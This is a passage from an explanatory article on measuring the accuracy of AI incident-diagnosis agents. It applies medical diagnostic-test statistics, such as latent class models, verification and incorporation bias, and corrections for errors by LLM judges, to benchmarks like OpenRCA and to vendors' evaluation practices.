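- Only the first says yes: pg × Se1 × (1 − Se2) + (1 − pg) × (1 − Sp1) × Sp2
- Only the second says yes: pg × (1 − Se1) × Se2 + (1 − pg) × Sp1 × (1 − Sp2)
- Both say no: pg × (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) + (1 − pg) × Sp1 × Sp2

The four shares add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which is also the number of unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two values of pg). A single population would provide three numbers for five unknowns, and many solutions would fit equally well. When the data determine a unique solution, statisticians call the model identifiable.

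Having enough numbers does not guarantee this. Deployments must also cause different shares of incidents in the two populations, because otherwise the second adds no new information. Both tests must be equally accurate in the two populations, which may not hold if, for example, teams that deploy daily have better telemetry. Finally, the evaluator must assume that the tests do better than chance, or the model could swap the two groups of incidents and estimate that a 95% accurate test is 5% accurate.

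In 1988, Walter and Irwig extended the approach to three tests in a single population. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible patterns of answers, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. For instance, all three say yes with this probability:

p × Se1 × Se2 × Se3 + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) × (1 − Sp3)

Walter and Irwig's data came from three radiologists who read chest images from 1,692 asbestos workers. When Lim and colleagues took the first radiologist's readings as the truth, the second found 52.3% of cases of thickened lung lining. The latent class model's estimates were 63.1% for the second radiologist and only 75.1% for the first.

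All of these equations assume conditional independence, as the first table does. If the errors are not conditionally independent, the model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the agent and the reviews have their usual error rates, their errors coincide as often as possible, and deployments cause 50% of incidents in one population and 10% in the other. Hui and Walter's equations then have the following solution.

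| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sensitivity | 90% | 100% |
| Agent's specificity | 90% | 95.3% |
| Reviews' sensitivity | 80% | 89.4% |
| Reviews' specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Share caused by deployments, first population | 50% | 47.6% |
| Share caused by deployments, second population | 10% | 14.0% |

The estimates reproduce every observed count exactly, so no check of the model's fit could reveal the mistake. The model's equations do not allow for errors shared by the agent and the reviews, so the agreement between them is attributed to accuracy.

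With more tests, the model can include shared errors. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, compared five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of diarrhoea, on samples from 623 patients. Three of the tests detect the bacterium's antigens, so the same unusual sample might produce a wrong result on all three. The model that assumed independent errors did not fit the data. A model that allowed those three tests to share errors fitted best, and it estimated that culture, the usual reference standard, finds 82.1% of infections.

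Even then, the data may not be enough to determine which tests share errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about dependence fitted the same data well but gave different accuracy figures. An evaluator has to choose between the models using knowledge of how the tests work.

Lim and colleagues recommend combining tests that rely on different biological methods. The equivalent for incidents might be an agent that reads telemetry, an engineer who reads the code change without seeing the dashboard, and a replay test. Running the same agent twice would not provide two independent tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* addresses the same problem in a bowel cancer screening test that patients take twice. Its model allows the two results to share errors, but it is identifiable only if we assume that both uses are equally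 accurate and that the reference standard never gives a false positive.

A more basic difficulty with incidents is also that a latent class model finds whatever hidden division best explains the pattern of answers, which need not match the evaluator's definition of a cause. If the agent, the reviewers and a third method all tend to blame any deployment that came shortly before an outage, the model may estimate how well they detect recent deployments rather than how well they identify causes.

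### The reliability of post-incident reviews

The 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity are invented figures, and the real values are hard to measure. A useful first step would be to have two teams review the same incidents without seeing each other's conclusions.

A small study by Gopal and Krishnan comes close to this. Two site reliability engineers separately judged 30 items from failed diagnoses on OpenRCA. For each item, they saw the correct answer, a model's answer and the extracted evidence, and decided whether the evidence was enough to identify the correct answer. They agreed on 85% of the 27 items on which both reached a decision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.625, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.91. Many of their disagreements concerned container processes that had stopped, where only one engineer recognised a restart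 in the pattern of memory and file activity.

This is weak evidence about post-incident reviews. The sample was very small, and the engineers already knew the answer, whereas reviewers have to find it. However, reviewers can question colleagues and run further queries.

Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Two independent reviewers with the invented error rates would agree on 84% of the 1,000 incidents, with a kappa of 0.59, even though each misses a fifth of the deployment-caused incidents. Reviewers who relied on the same misleading dashboard could agree more often without being more accurate. They might also share an incentive to omit some causes, like the hospital teams Peerally and colleagues describe, who left out causes that their organisation felt unable to address.

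### Disputed labels in OpenRCA

Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that some of the benchmark's recorded causes cannot be inferred from the telemetry. Traversal sells a competing approach to incident diagnosis, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it gives three specific examples from the bank's system:

- The record says that the database Mysql02 had high memory use from 14:57 on 4 March 2021. Traversal says that memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time.
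- The record blames high disk use on apache01. Traversal found anomalies in 13 components, many of which had more than apache01 did.
- The record blames a high processor load on IG01. Traversal found nearly identical patterns in IG01 and IG02, and IG01's response time actually fell during the incident.

The labels in these examples may still be correct. Mysql02 may well have had a memory fault that did not show up in its metrics. Whether the agent's failure to find it should count as an error depends on whether the index test is the agent alone or the agent together with its telemetry. In medicine, a scan that cannot show a small tumour has missed it, however skilled the radiologist. A company that wants to know how often its agent and telemetry together find the cause should keep such cases, but a researcher comparing how well agents reason should remove them, because an agent could only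 get them right by a lucky guess.

Anyone can check the Mysql02 claim by plotting the memory data in the public benchmark. The audit by Gopal and Krishnan cannot settle it because it covers a different part of OpenRCA, 70 cases from one deployment of the online market. The component named in the label had abnormal metrics in 69 of those cases, and in 65 of them an anomaly fell within a minute of the recorded start time. So there was nearly always some evidence for the label, though other components may have looked just as suspicious.

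In the audit, Gopal and Krishnan also gave a model the correct answer and asked it to find supporting evidence. It found no evidence for the component in 1 case and none for the reason in 8 cases (11%). An agent that wasn't given the answer would probably find more cases ambiguous. But Gopal and Krishnan attribute one of the failures to the thresholds they used to extract anomalies, not to the telemetry.

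They also found problems with how the cases were constructed. Many cases contain traces of a neighbouring fault, because each case covers 30 minutes of telemetry and the median interval between faults in this part of the benchmark was 26.6 minutes. All 25 labels that name a whole service give a reason that applies to a container. The audit did not check whether any label was true.

These findings make it plausible that some OpenRCA labels cannot be recovered from the telemetry, but they do not show how many, because Traversal chose its three examples from 136 bank cases. Xu and colleagues had engineers remove records whose telemetry showed no cause, so if Traversal is right about Mysql02, the engineers missed at least one such record.

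### Claims on which the record is silent

Records can also be incomplete. A review of the Cloudflare outage might mention the permissions change but not the query that failed to specify a database. An agent that reported both would be correct, but a strict evaluator might penalise it for the second claim. incident.io's guide to grading investigations, *measuring accuracy*, avoids this by counting a claim against the agent only if the recorded cause rules it out.

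The rule is fair to an agent that discovers more than the reviewers did, but it also leaves invented claims unpenalized. If the same agent added that the oversized file had taken down Cloudflare's status page, a short review might not mention the status page, and the false claim would not lower the agent's score. The score therefore depends partly on how much the reviewers wrote, and a company that kept its reviews brief would count fewer errors.

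Evaluators can limit this problem by counting the unsettled claims separately. Suppose an agent makes 500 claims, of which the records support 300, contradict 50 and leave 150 unsettled. If the records are otherwise correct, between 10% and 40% of the claims are false. Checking a random sample of the 150 would narrow the range. Separate counting does not help when the record is wrong rather than incomplete, and incidents with no recorded cause need different treatment.

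### Whether fault injection avoids the problem

Even when researchers inject a fault themselves, and so know what they broke, that fault may not have caused a failure. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected 9,152 faults into the TrainTicket booking system and found that in 84.4% of cases users would not have noticed more errors or slower responses.

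Fang and colleagues kept only the 1,430 cases with a visible effect on users. Some of the other faults were too weak to have one. Others were so strong that the operating system stopped the program using up the memory or processor time, which ended the fault. Many faults in the code had no effect because the simulated customers never used the broken function.

Existing benchmarks often omit this check. Fang and colleagues found no pronounced symptom in any service in 18% of 737 cases from 11 public datasets. An agent that reported no failure in such a case would score zero, although it might have described the telemetry correctly.

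Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can wrongly dismiss a subtle but real slowdown as harmless. If an evaluator then reused the discarded cases to test for false alarms, an agent's correct report of the slowdown would count as a false alarm.

Test systems can also contain faults that nobody recorded. Before their experiments, Fang and colleagues found that several TrainTicket services had too little memory, which caused random delays under heavy traffic. They fixed the problem, but an agent diagnosing the original system could have correctly blamed the memory settings. They left another dataset, GAIA, out of part of their study because its labels omit many injected faults that appear in its logs.

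An injected fault can also trigger a hidden one. If a brief network delay exposes an unlimited retry setting in the checkout service, the record will list the delay as the cause. An agent that reports the retry setting scores zero, even though an engineer would want to fix that setting. *LEMMA-RCA* (2024), which presents a dataset of system failures, compares the anomalies in each case with those expected from the injected fault. This comparison can reveal an injected fault that did nothing or had strange effects, but not a second fault with similar symptoms.

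Fault injection still has an important advantage over reviews because its labels come from the experiment rather than from someone's interpretation of the telemetry. An agent is less likely to reproduce an error in these labels, so the errors will usually lower its score, whereas errors in reviews can also raise it.

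## Missing causes and causes recorded with the agent's help

Engineers end many incidents with a restart and never find the cause, and accuracy figures usually leave these incidents out. In other cases, engineers record a cause only after reading the agent's diagnosis, so the diagnosis may have influenced the answer it is scored against.

### Patients who never have the definitive test

According to one study, pain in the lower right abdomen has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5% for appendicitis in children. These figures imply that the pain is about as common in children without appendicitis as in those with it. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain why this is misleading. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix found during surgery, so the study included only the 1,366 children who had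 an operation. Surgeons rarely operated on a child without the pain, so the study left out most of the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

Verification bias arises when the true condition is established for only a non-random subset of cases. Doctors usually order the definitive test more often for patients with a positive result on the test being evaluated than for patients with a negative one. Many false negatives then go undiscovered, which raises the apparent sensitivity, and many true negatives go uncounted, which lowers the apparent specificity.

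In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which doctors scan 500 people for cancer and biopsy 115 of them.

| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 / 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 / 60). In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that estimates the missing biopsy results. It assumes that people with the same scan result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer,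 which implies 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 / 117) and the corrected specificity is 91% (350 / 383).

Let N1 and N2 be the numbers of people with positive and negative results, and let d1 and d2 be the shares of verified people in each group who have the condition.

Corrected sensitivity = N1 × d1 / (N1 × d1 + N2 × d2)

Corrected specificity = N2 × (1 − d2) / [N2 × (1 − d2) + N1 × (1 − d1)]

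The correction works if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. If doctors also chose patients for biopsy because they looked ill, d2 will be too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption because the data they would need are missing.

### Incidents without a recorded cause

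Resolve AI, which sells an incident agent, says in *How do you evaluate an AI agent that investigates production systems?* that people often never establish what caused an alert. Suppose a company has recorded causes for 600 of its 1,000 incidents, and its agent is right on 480 of those 600, or 80%.

If the company knows nothing about the other 400, the agent could have been right on none of them or all of them, so its accuracy over the 1,000 incidents is somewhere between 48% and 88%. In a similar check for medical studies, researchers count every unverified patient first as diseased and then as healthy (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016, *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*).

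The company can narrow this range if it knows why causes are missing. For example, it might investigate every major incident but only a third of the minor ones.

| | Incidents | With a recorded cause | Agent right | Accuracy | Estimated right answers over all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 400 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 360 |
| Minor | 600 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 720 |

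Major incidents make up 40% of all incidents but two thirds of those with a recorded cause, and the agent diagnoses them more accurately than minor ones. Counting each minor incident with a recorded cause three times corrects for this and gives an accuracy of 72%. This adapts Begg and Greenes's method by using severity in place of the scan result.

The 72% estimate assumes that the 200 verified minor incidents are typical of all 600. They may not be, because engineers could have recorded a cause mainly when it was easy to find. If the agent was right on only 30% of the 400 unverified incidents, its true accuracy is 60%. Weighting by other characteristics, such as type of service or time of day, would help only if those characteristics explain which causes are missing.

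Reweighting is also unreliable when a group contains few verified cases, and impossible when it contains none. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no false negatives. A single false negative would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%. Similarly, if the company had investigated only five of its 600 minor incidents, each would stand for 120, and one changed verdict would move the agent's overall accuracy by 12 percentage points.

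A company might fill in missing causes with a simpler reference standard, for example by holding a full review after each major incident but accepting the on-call engineer's one-line note for each minor one. Medical researchers call this differential verification, and de Groot and colleagues illustrate its risks with a test for broken elbows that checks whether the patient can straighten the arm. Patients who could not were due an X-ray, while most of those who could received a telephone call a week or so later. The published results treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used these to estimate what X-rays of everyone would have shown, the test no longer met its target of being right in at least 97% of the cases it cleared. Like the telephone call, an engineer's note that "the restart fixed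 it" confirms that the trouble stopped but doesn't identify the cause, so the company should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of record.

### Investigations that incident.io leaves unscored

incident.io, the company that grades its agent's past investigations by their likely consequences, scores an investigation only if it meets two conditions. The responders must have established the cause, and the agent must have offered a hypothesis before they did. Investigations that fail either condition appear in the customer's table as "Not scored".

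The company set the first condition because it can't check a hypothesis without a known cause. This is true, but excluding these incidents can still change the agent's score. Incidents closed without a recorded cause may be the hardest ones, which the agent probably got wrong too, so excluding them would raise its score. They may also include trivial incidents, such as a server that ran out of memory and recovered after a restart. If the agent explained these correctly but nobody recorded the cause, excluding them lowers its score.

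The agent can also influence which incidents end up with a known cause. Suppose it correctly diagnoses 40 of 100 difficult incidents, and responders confirm all 40 by following its lead. In the other 60, they have to manage without useful help and find the cause only 20 times. The agent is then right in 40 of 60 scored incidents, or 67%, although it was right in only 40% of them all. (This simplifies incident.io's grades to right and wrong.)

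The company's reason for the second condition is that if responders found the cause first, or knew it from the start, "there's nothing to grade". Another good reason to exclude late hypotheses is that the agent can repeat a cause that an engineer has already posted in the incident channel. According to incident.io's *How investigations work*, the agent keeps revising its hypothesis as new messages arrive there. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a similar precaution in a study of bladder tumours, where radiologists interpreted a CT scan before anyone examined the bladder directly, so that they could not know the answer.

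Suppose responders establish the cause of 100 incidents. The agent offers a hypothesis before they do in 70 of them and is right in 49, so its score is 70% if the other 30 are excluded. If those 30 had obvious causes that the agent would also have found, its accuracy over all 100 would be 79%, and excluding them lowered its score. But if the agent was too slow or had no hypothesis, it failed to help responders in those 30 incidents and gave a correct and timely diagnosis in only 49% of the total.

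Excluding incidents whose cause was known from the start seems fair, since they show nothing about the agent. It is harder to defend excluding incidents in which an engineer found the cause while the agent was still working. A company could report these separately, as the share of incidents in which its agent offered no hypothesis in time.

Customers who run their own tests can introduce the same selection. incident.io's *AI Root Cause Analysis* advises prospective buyers to try an agent on five to ten closed incidents for which they "definitively know the root cause". This makes the answers easy to grade, but it limits the trial to incidents that the buyer's engineers could already solve.

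### When the agent's answer shapes the record

Incorporation bias arises when the index test's result helps to determine the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for heart failure in which two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. The cardiologists saw the patients' chest X-rays but not the blood test results. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best predictor of heart failure among the other findings the study reported. Kohn and colleagues conclude that this result shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size.

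When an engineer records a cause with the agent's help, the agent's diagnosis itself influences the record. This differs from errors that an agent and its reviewers share without communicating. For example, an engineer might read the agent's suggestion that a new release probably caused the outage, find that a release went out ten minutes earlier, and record it as the cause. Without the suggestion, the engineer might have kept looking and found the actual cause, an expired certificate. Pavlou and colleagues describe a comparable effect in radiology, where someone who knows that the first test was positive may look harder for signs of disease in the second.

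incident.io's second condition makes this more likely. The agent posts its current hypothesis in the incident channel, and the company scores only incidents in which a hypothesis came before the responders' conclusion. The rule prevents the agent from getting credit for copying the responders, but it means that in the scored incidents the responders usually had a chance to copy the agent. incident.io also offers software that drafts the post-incident review, partly from the agent's findings. The company describes the draft as a starting point for people to edit, but a tired engineer may leave the paragraph about the cause as it is.

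A recorded cause can be correct even if the agent suggested it. If the agent blames a release and the engineer then tests this by showing that the fault appears with the new version and disappears with the old one, the recorded cause is as reliable as any other. The bias comes from wrong diagnoses that responders accept. Rolling back the release is weaker confirmation than this test, because a rollback also restarts the servers, and the restart may have ended the outage.

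How much incorporation bias matters depends on the reported accuracy. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of scans for detecting blocked shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had seen the scans. The scans still performed poorly, so Worster and Carpenter think the bias hardly affects the conclusion, since the true accuracy was probably even worse. They consider the bias a serious problem when a study reports excellent accuracy. By the same reasoning, a score of 40% against records that the agent influenced is still evidence that the agent performs poorly, but a score of 95% might mean either that the agent is good or that engineers trusted its diagnoses when they recorded the causes.

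### How Datadog builds its labels

Barton describes in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* how Datadog came to use its agent, Bits Investigation, to help write the recorded causes in its test set. Engineers first labelled Datadog's own alerts by hand, which took too much of their time and covered too few kinds of failure. The company then began turning customers' feedback on real investigations into labels, each consisting of a root cause and the queries needed to recreate the evidence. This made label creation about ten times faster, too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

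Bits now prepares each label before a person sees it. It starts from the customer's feedback, gathers related signals and replaces vague statements with precise ones. For example, it can turn "it was slow" into a statement about high latency in a particular service. It then builds a causal chain from the original alert to the root cause. Each label receives confidence scores for qualities such as thoroughness, specificity and accuracy, and any label below a threshold goes to a human reviewer. Datadog also ran alignment studies comparing the generated causes with the judgment of human experts.

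Barton reports that validation time per label fell by more than 95% in one week and that the quality of the recorded causes rose by roughly 30%. Datadog now tests the agent every week on tens of thousands of scenarios. With a set this large, testers can detect a change that helps with one technology but harms another, which they might not be able to do with a few hundred handmade labels. The agent also has an easier task when it prepares a label than when it investigates, because the customer's feedback may already contain the answer.

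The protection is weaker when the feedback adds little. A customer who clicks "correct" after reading a persuasive report may not have checked the diagnosis, so a label built from that click largely repeats the agent's diagnosis. Even when the customer names the true cause, Bits supplies many of the steps leading to it. Because Datadog also grades how its agent investigates, a later version may earn credit for investigating as an earlier version did.

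Suppose an agent is right in 700 of 1,000 incidents and proposes a label for each. Reviewers correct 200 of the 300 mistakes and accept the other 100. The agent now scores 80% against these labels, although its true accuracy is 70%. A new agent is right in 80% of every group of incidents and never repeats the old agent's accepted mistakes. It matches 720 of the 900 correct labels and none of the 100 wrong ones, so it scores 72%. The company would measure a drop of eight percentage points, although true accuracy rose by ten.

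These numbers are invented, and Datadog's reviewers may catch nearly every mistake. Barton gives no agreement rate for the alignment studies and does not say whether the experts judged the incidents before or after seeing the agent's version. The confidence threshold helps only if wrong labels tend to score low, and a coherent but mistaken explanation might score well on thoroughness and specificity. The 30% improvement refers to causes that would hold up under a "5 Whys" analysis, but Card's hospital example shows that a deep chain of whys can still leave out other causes.

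Relying on feedback can also cause verification bias, since customers may comment mostly on investigations that impressed or annoyed them. Datadog looks for hard cases in its negative feedback, which probably makes its test set harder than its customers' usual incidents. Hard cases are useful for improving the agent, but the pass rate on these labels could be higher or lower than the agent's accuracy in daily use.

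### Independent records and random audits

The most direct safeguard against incorporation bias is blinded adjudication, in which the people who determine the cause do not see the agent's diagnosis. Two engineers might receive an incident's telemetry, code changes and tickets, without the agent's messages, and write down what they think caused it. Someone else would then compare their conclusion with the agent's. If the company is comparing several agents, it has to hide all their diagnoses from the engineers, or it may repeat the mistake with the chest X-rays.

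Removing the agent's messages may not hide its diagnosis from the adjudicators, because a responder may have repeated it, for example by writing "looks like it's the cache after all". The company can avoid this by running the agent in the background and hiding its findings until the responders have settled on the cause. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident in which the company's assistant investigated in the background and found the cause in eight minutes. The on-call engineers reached the same conclusion 20 minutes later. One incident chosen by the vendor is weak evidence of accuracy, but the engineers' agreement is better evidence than it would be if they had read the assistant's answer first.

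A company might hide the agent's diagnosis from responders only in a random sample of minor incidents, because hiding it during a serious outage could prolong the outage. Suppose the recorded cause then matches the agent's diagnosis in 85% of incidents where responders saw the diagnosis and 70% where they did not. Some of the gap may come from correct diagnoses that helped responders find causes they would otherwise have missed, and the rest from wrong diagnoses that they copied. Blinded adjudication of incidents from both groups would help to separate the two.

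Leaving the index test out of the reference standard also helps. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that a composite standard avoids incorporation bias if it combines only other tests. A company could therefore build its labels from engineers' reviews and replay tests, and use its agent only to collect the relevant logs.

The best remedy for verification bias is to investigate a random sample of the unexplained incidents. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients lack the definitive test, but few published applications. Random sampling needs much less mathematics than these methods. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a cervical cancer study that, by design, gave the definitive examination to a random subset of the women whose first test looked normal.

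In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 incidents had no recorded cause. Suppose engineers investigate 100 of these at random, establish the cause of 80 and find that the agent was right on 40 of those. The agent may have been right or wrong on the remaining 20, so it was right on between 40% and 60% of the sample. If the same is true of all 400, its overall accuracy is between 64% and 72%. Sampling error widens this range by three or four percentage points at each end, but it is still much narrower than the original range of 48% to 88%.

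The company has to choose the sample soon after the incidents close, because monitoring systems delete old telemetry. Barton calls saving it "a one-way door" because Datadog cannot reconstruct expired evidence. The same audit should include some labels that passed the confidence threshold without human review. The auditors should work out the cause themselves before seeing the proposed label, or they may accept it for the same reasons others did.

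Finally, a company can finalize its labels before anyone sees the output of the agent under test. It would store each recorded cause with a date and log any later change. To avoid the bias of discrepant analysis, engineers could send the incidents where the agent's answer contradicts the record to blinded adjudicators, mixed with a random selection of others. They could then publish the agent's score against both the original and the revised labels.

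## Language models as graders

Even when the recorded cause is right, someone has to decide whether an agent's written diagnosis matches it. That can be a lot of work. Clark and colleagues had up to 2,160 diagnoses to grade, from four pairings of agent and model. Like many evaluators, they used a judge model, a language model that compares each diagnosis with the record and returns a verdict.

A judge model is itself a diagnostic test. Its target condition is a match between the diagnosis and the recorded cause, and its reference standard is the verdict of careful human graders who read the same two texts. Its sensitivity is the share of matching diagnoses it passes, and its specificity is the share of non-matching diagnoses it fails.

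A judge's errors are separate from errors in the record. Suppose the record for the payment incident lists the release's unlimited cache as the cause, and an agent answers that the new version never deletes stored objects. A judge that fails this answer makes a grading error. If the record instead wrongly lists an expired certificate, the judge is right to fail the answer, and the error is in the record. Correcting for the judge's errors can recover the share of diagnoses that match the records, but not the share that are correct.

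### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge passes some diagnoses correctly and others by mistake. If "accuracy" means the share of diagnoses that truly match the record, then:

Observed pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for accuracy gives the correction:

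Accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test. The same formula estimates the true share of deployment-caused incidents from imperfect reviews.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models, using the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

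| True accuracy | Correct passes | Mistaken passes | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1.5% | 87% |

An observed accuracy of 60% therefore means a true accuracy of 50%, and an observed 42% means a true 20%. This judge overstates the accuracy of agents whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for those above 75%. It also shrinks every difference between agents by 40%, so a true difference of 30 points appears as 18 points.

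### Estimating the judge's error rates

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set, which is a sample of diagnoses that both humans and the judge have graded. Clark and colleagues had an expert label 100 diagnoses, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95. The agreement rate alone isn't enough for the correction, because the five disagreements could all be mistaken passes, all mistaken failures, or a mixture that cancels out.

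Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, agreed with the expert on 85% and 88% of the diagnoses, but with each other on 97%. Clark and colleagues take the high agreement between the two judges as a sign that verdicts depend more on their checklist than on the choice of model. But it also suggests that the two judges make many of the same mistakes.

Estimated error rates are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues carry that uncertainty into the final interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected accuracy is:

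Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + a² × Se(1 − Se)/m1] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate over n diagnoses, a is the corrected accuracy, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m0 wrong diagnoses and m1 right ones.

Suppose the 90%/70% judge passes 60% of 1,000 diagnoses, and its error rates were estimated from a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect diagnoses. The corrected accuracy is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report an interval of 57% to 63%, which excludes 50%. Grading 10,000 diagnoses instead of 1,000 would move each end of the corrected interval by only about one point, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

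Lee and colleagues also show that evaluators can gain precision by dividing the human labels unevenly between correct and wrong diagnoses. If most diagnoses are wrong, mistaken passes matter more than mistaken failures, so more labels should go to wrong diagnoses. At a pass rate of 42%, their rule would assign about 140 of 200 labels to wrong diagnoses.

Sometimes it is better to have humans grade a random sample than to use a judge. To estimate an accuracy near 50% to within five points, an evaluator needs about 384 human grades. Reaching the same precision with the 90%/70% judge and the Rogan–Gladen correction takes about 640 calibration labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of diagnoses. With a 95%/95% judge, it takes only about 90. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction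 to beat human grading alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough. But predicting which answer people will prefer is probably harder than deciding whether two texts name the same cause.

### Prediction-powered and efficient estimators

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction for combining human and judge labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled cases and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled ones. For example, if the judge passes 61% of the unlabelled diagnoses, and passes 60% of the labelled ones while humans pass 50%, the estimate is 61% minus 10 points, or 51%.

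*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with an efficient estimator, which has the smallest variance achievable in large samples. For pass-or-fail grades, this estimator uses the share of correct diagnoses among those the judge passed and among those it failed. With the 90%/70% judge and a true accuracy of 50%, these shares are 75% and 12.5%. Weighting them by the 60% pass rate and 40% fail rate gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5%, or 50%. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, gives equivalent results in large samples because it relies less on the judge when the judge is weak.

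The table shows 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated with Chen and colleagues' variance formulas. The calculations are for 1,000 diagnoses with a true accuracy of 50%, of which humans label a random 100.

| Method | Judge at 60%/60% | Judge at 90%/70% | Judge at 95%/95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.8 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±51 | ±13.7 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered | ±12.8 | ±9.1 | ±5.5 |
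| Efficient, or PPI++ | ±9.6 | ±8.0 | ±5.1 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable with a weak judge because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a J of 0.2, so the correction multiplies sampling error by five. The efficient estimator does no worse than human labels alone, but with a weak judge it is barely better.

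Chen and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the cases labelled. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the efficient methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

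If human labels are scarce, an evaluator can also rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labels to set a likely range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the accuracy that best fits all the data within those ranges. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it if the true rates lie outside the ranges. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

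### One calibration set for several agents

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to calibrate a judge once and use the result for a whole leaderboard. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent.

The other methods need more than this. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the 90%/70% judge on an agent that is right half the time, then applies the results to another that is right 20% of the time and has a pass rate of 42%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 20%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10-point error found in the calibration set and gives 32%. The efficient method reuses the calibration set's shares of correct diagnoses, 75% among passes and 12.5% among fails, and gives 39%.

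But the judge's error rates may well differ between agents. Suppose one agent names a single cause in a sentence, and another writes a long report that mentions several possibilities. Both are right half the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 70% for the short answers but only 50% for the reports, because it often finds something in them that resembles the record. The pass rates are then 60% and 70%. If the evaluator corrects both using the error rates for short answers, the estimated accuracies are 50% and 67%. The correction widens the gap from 10 to 17 percentage points, even though the agents are equally accurate.

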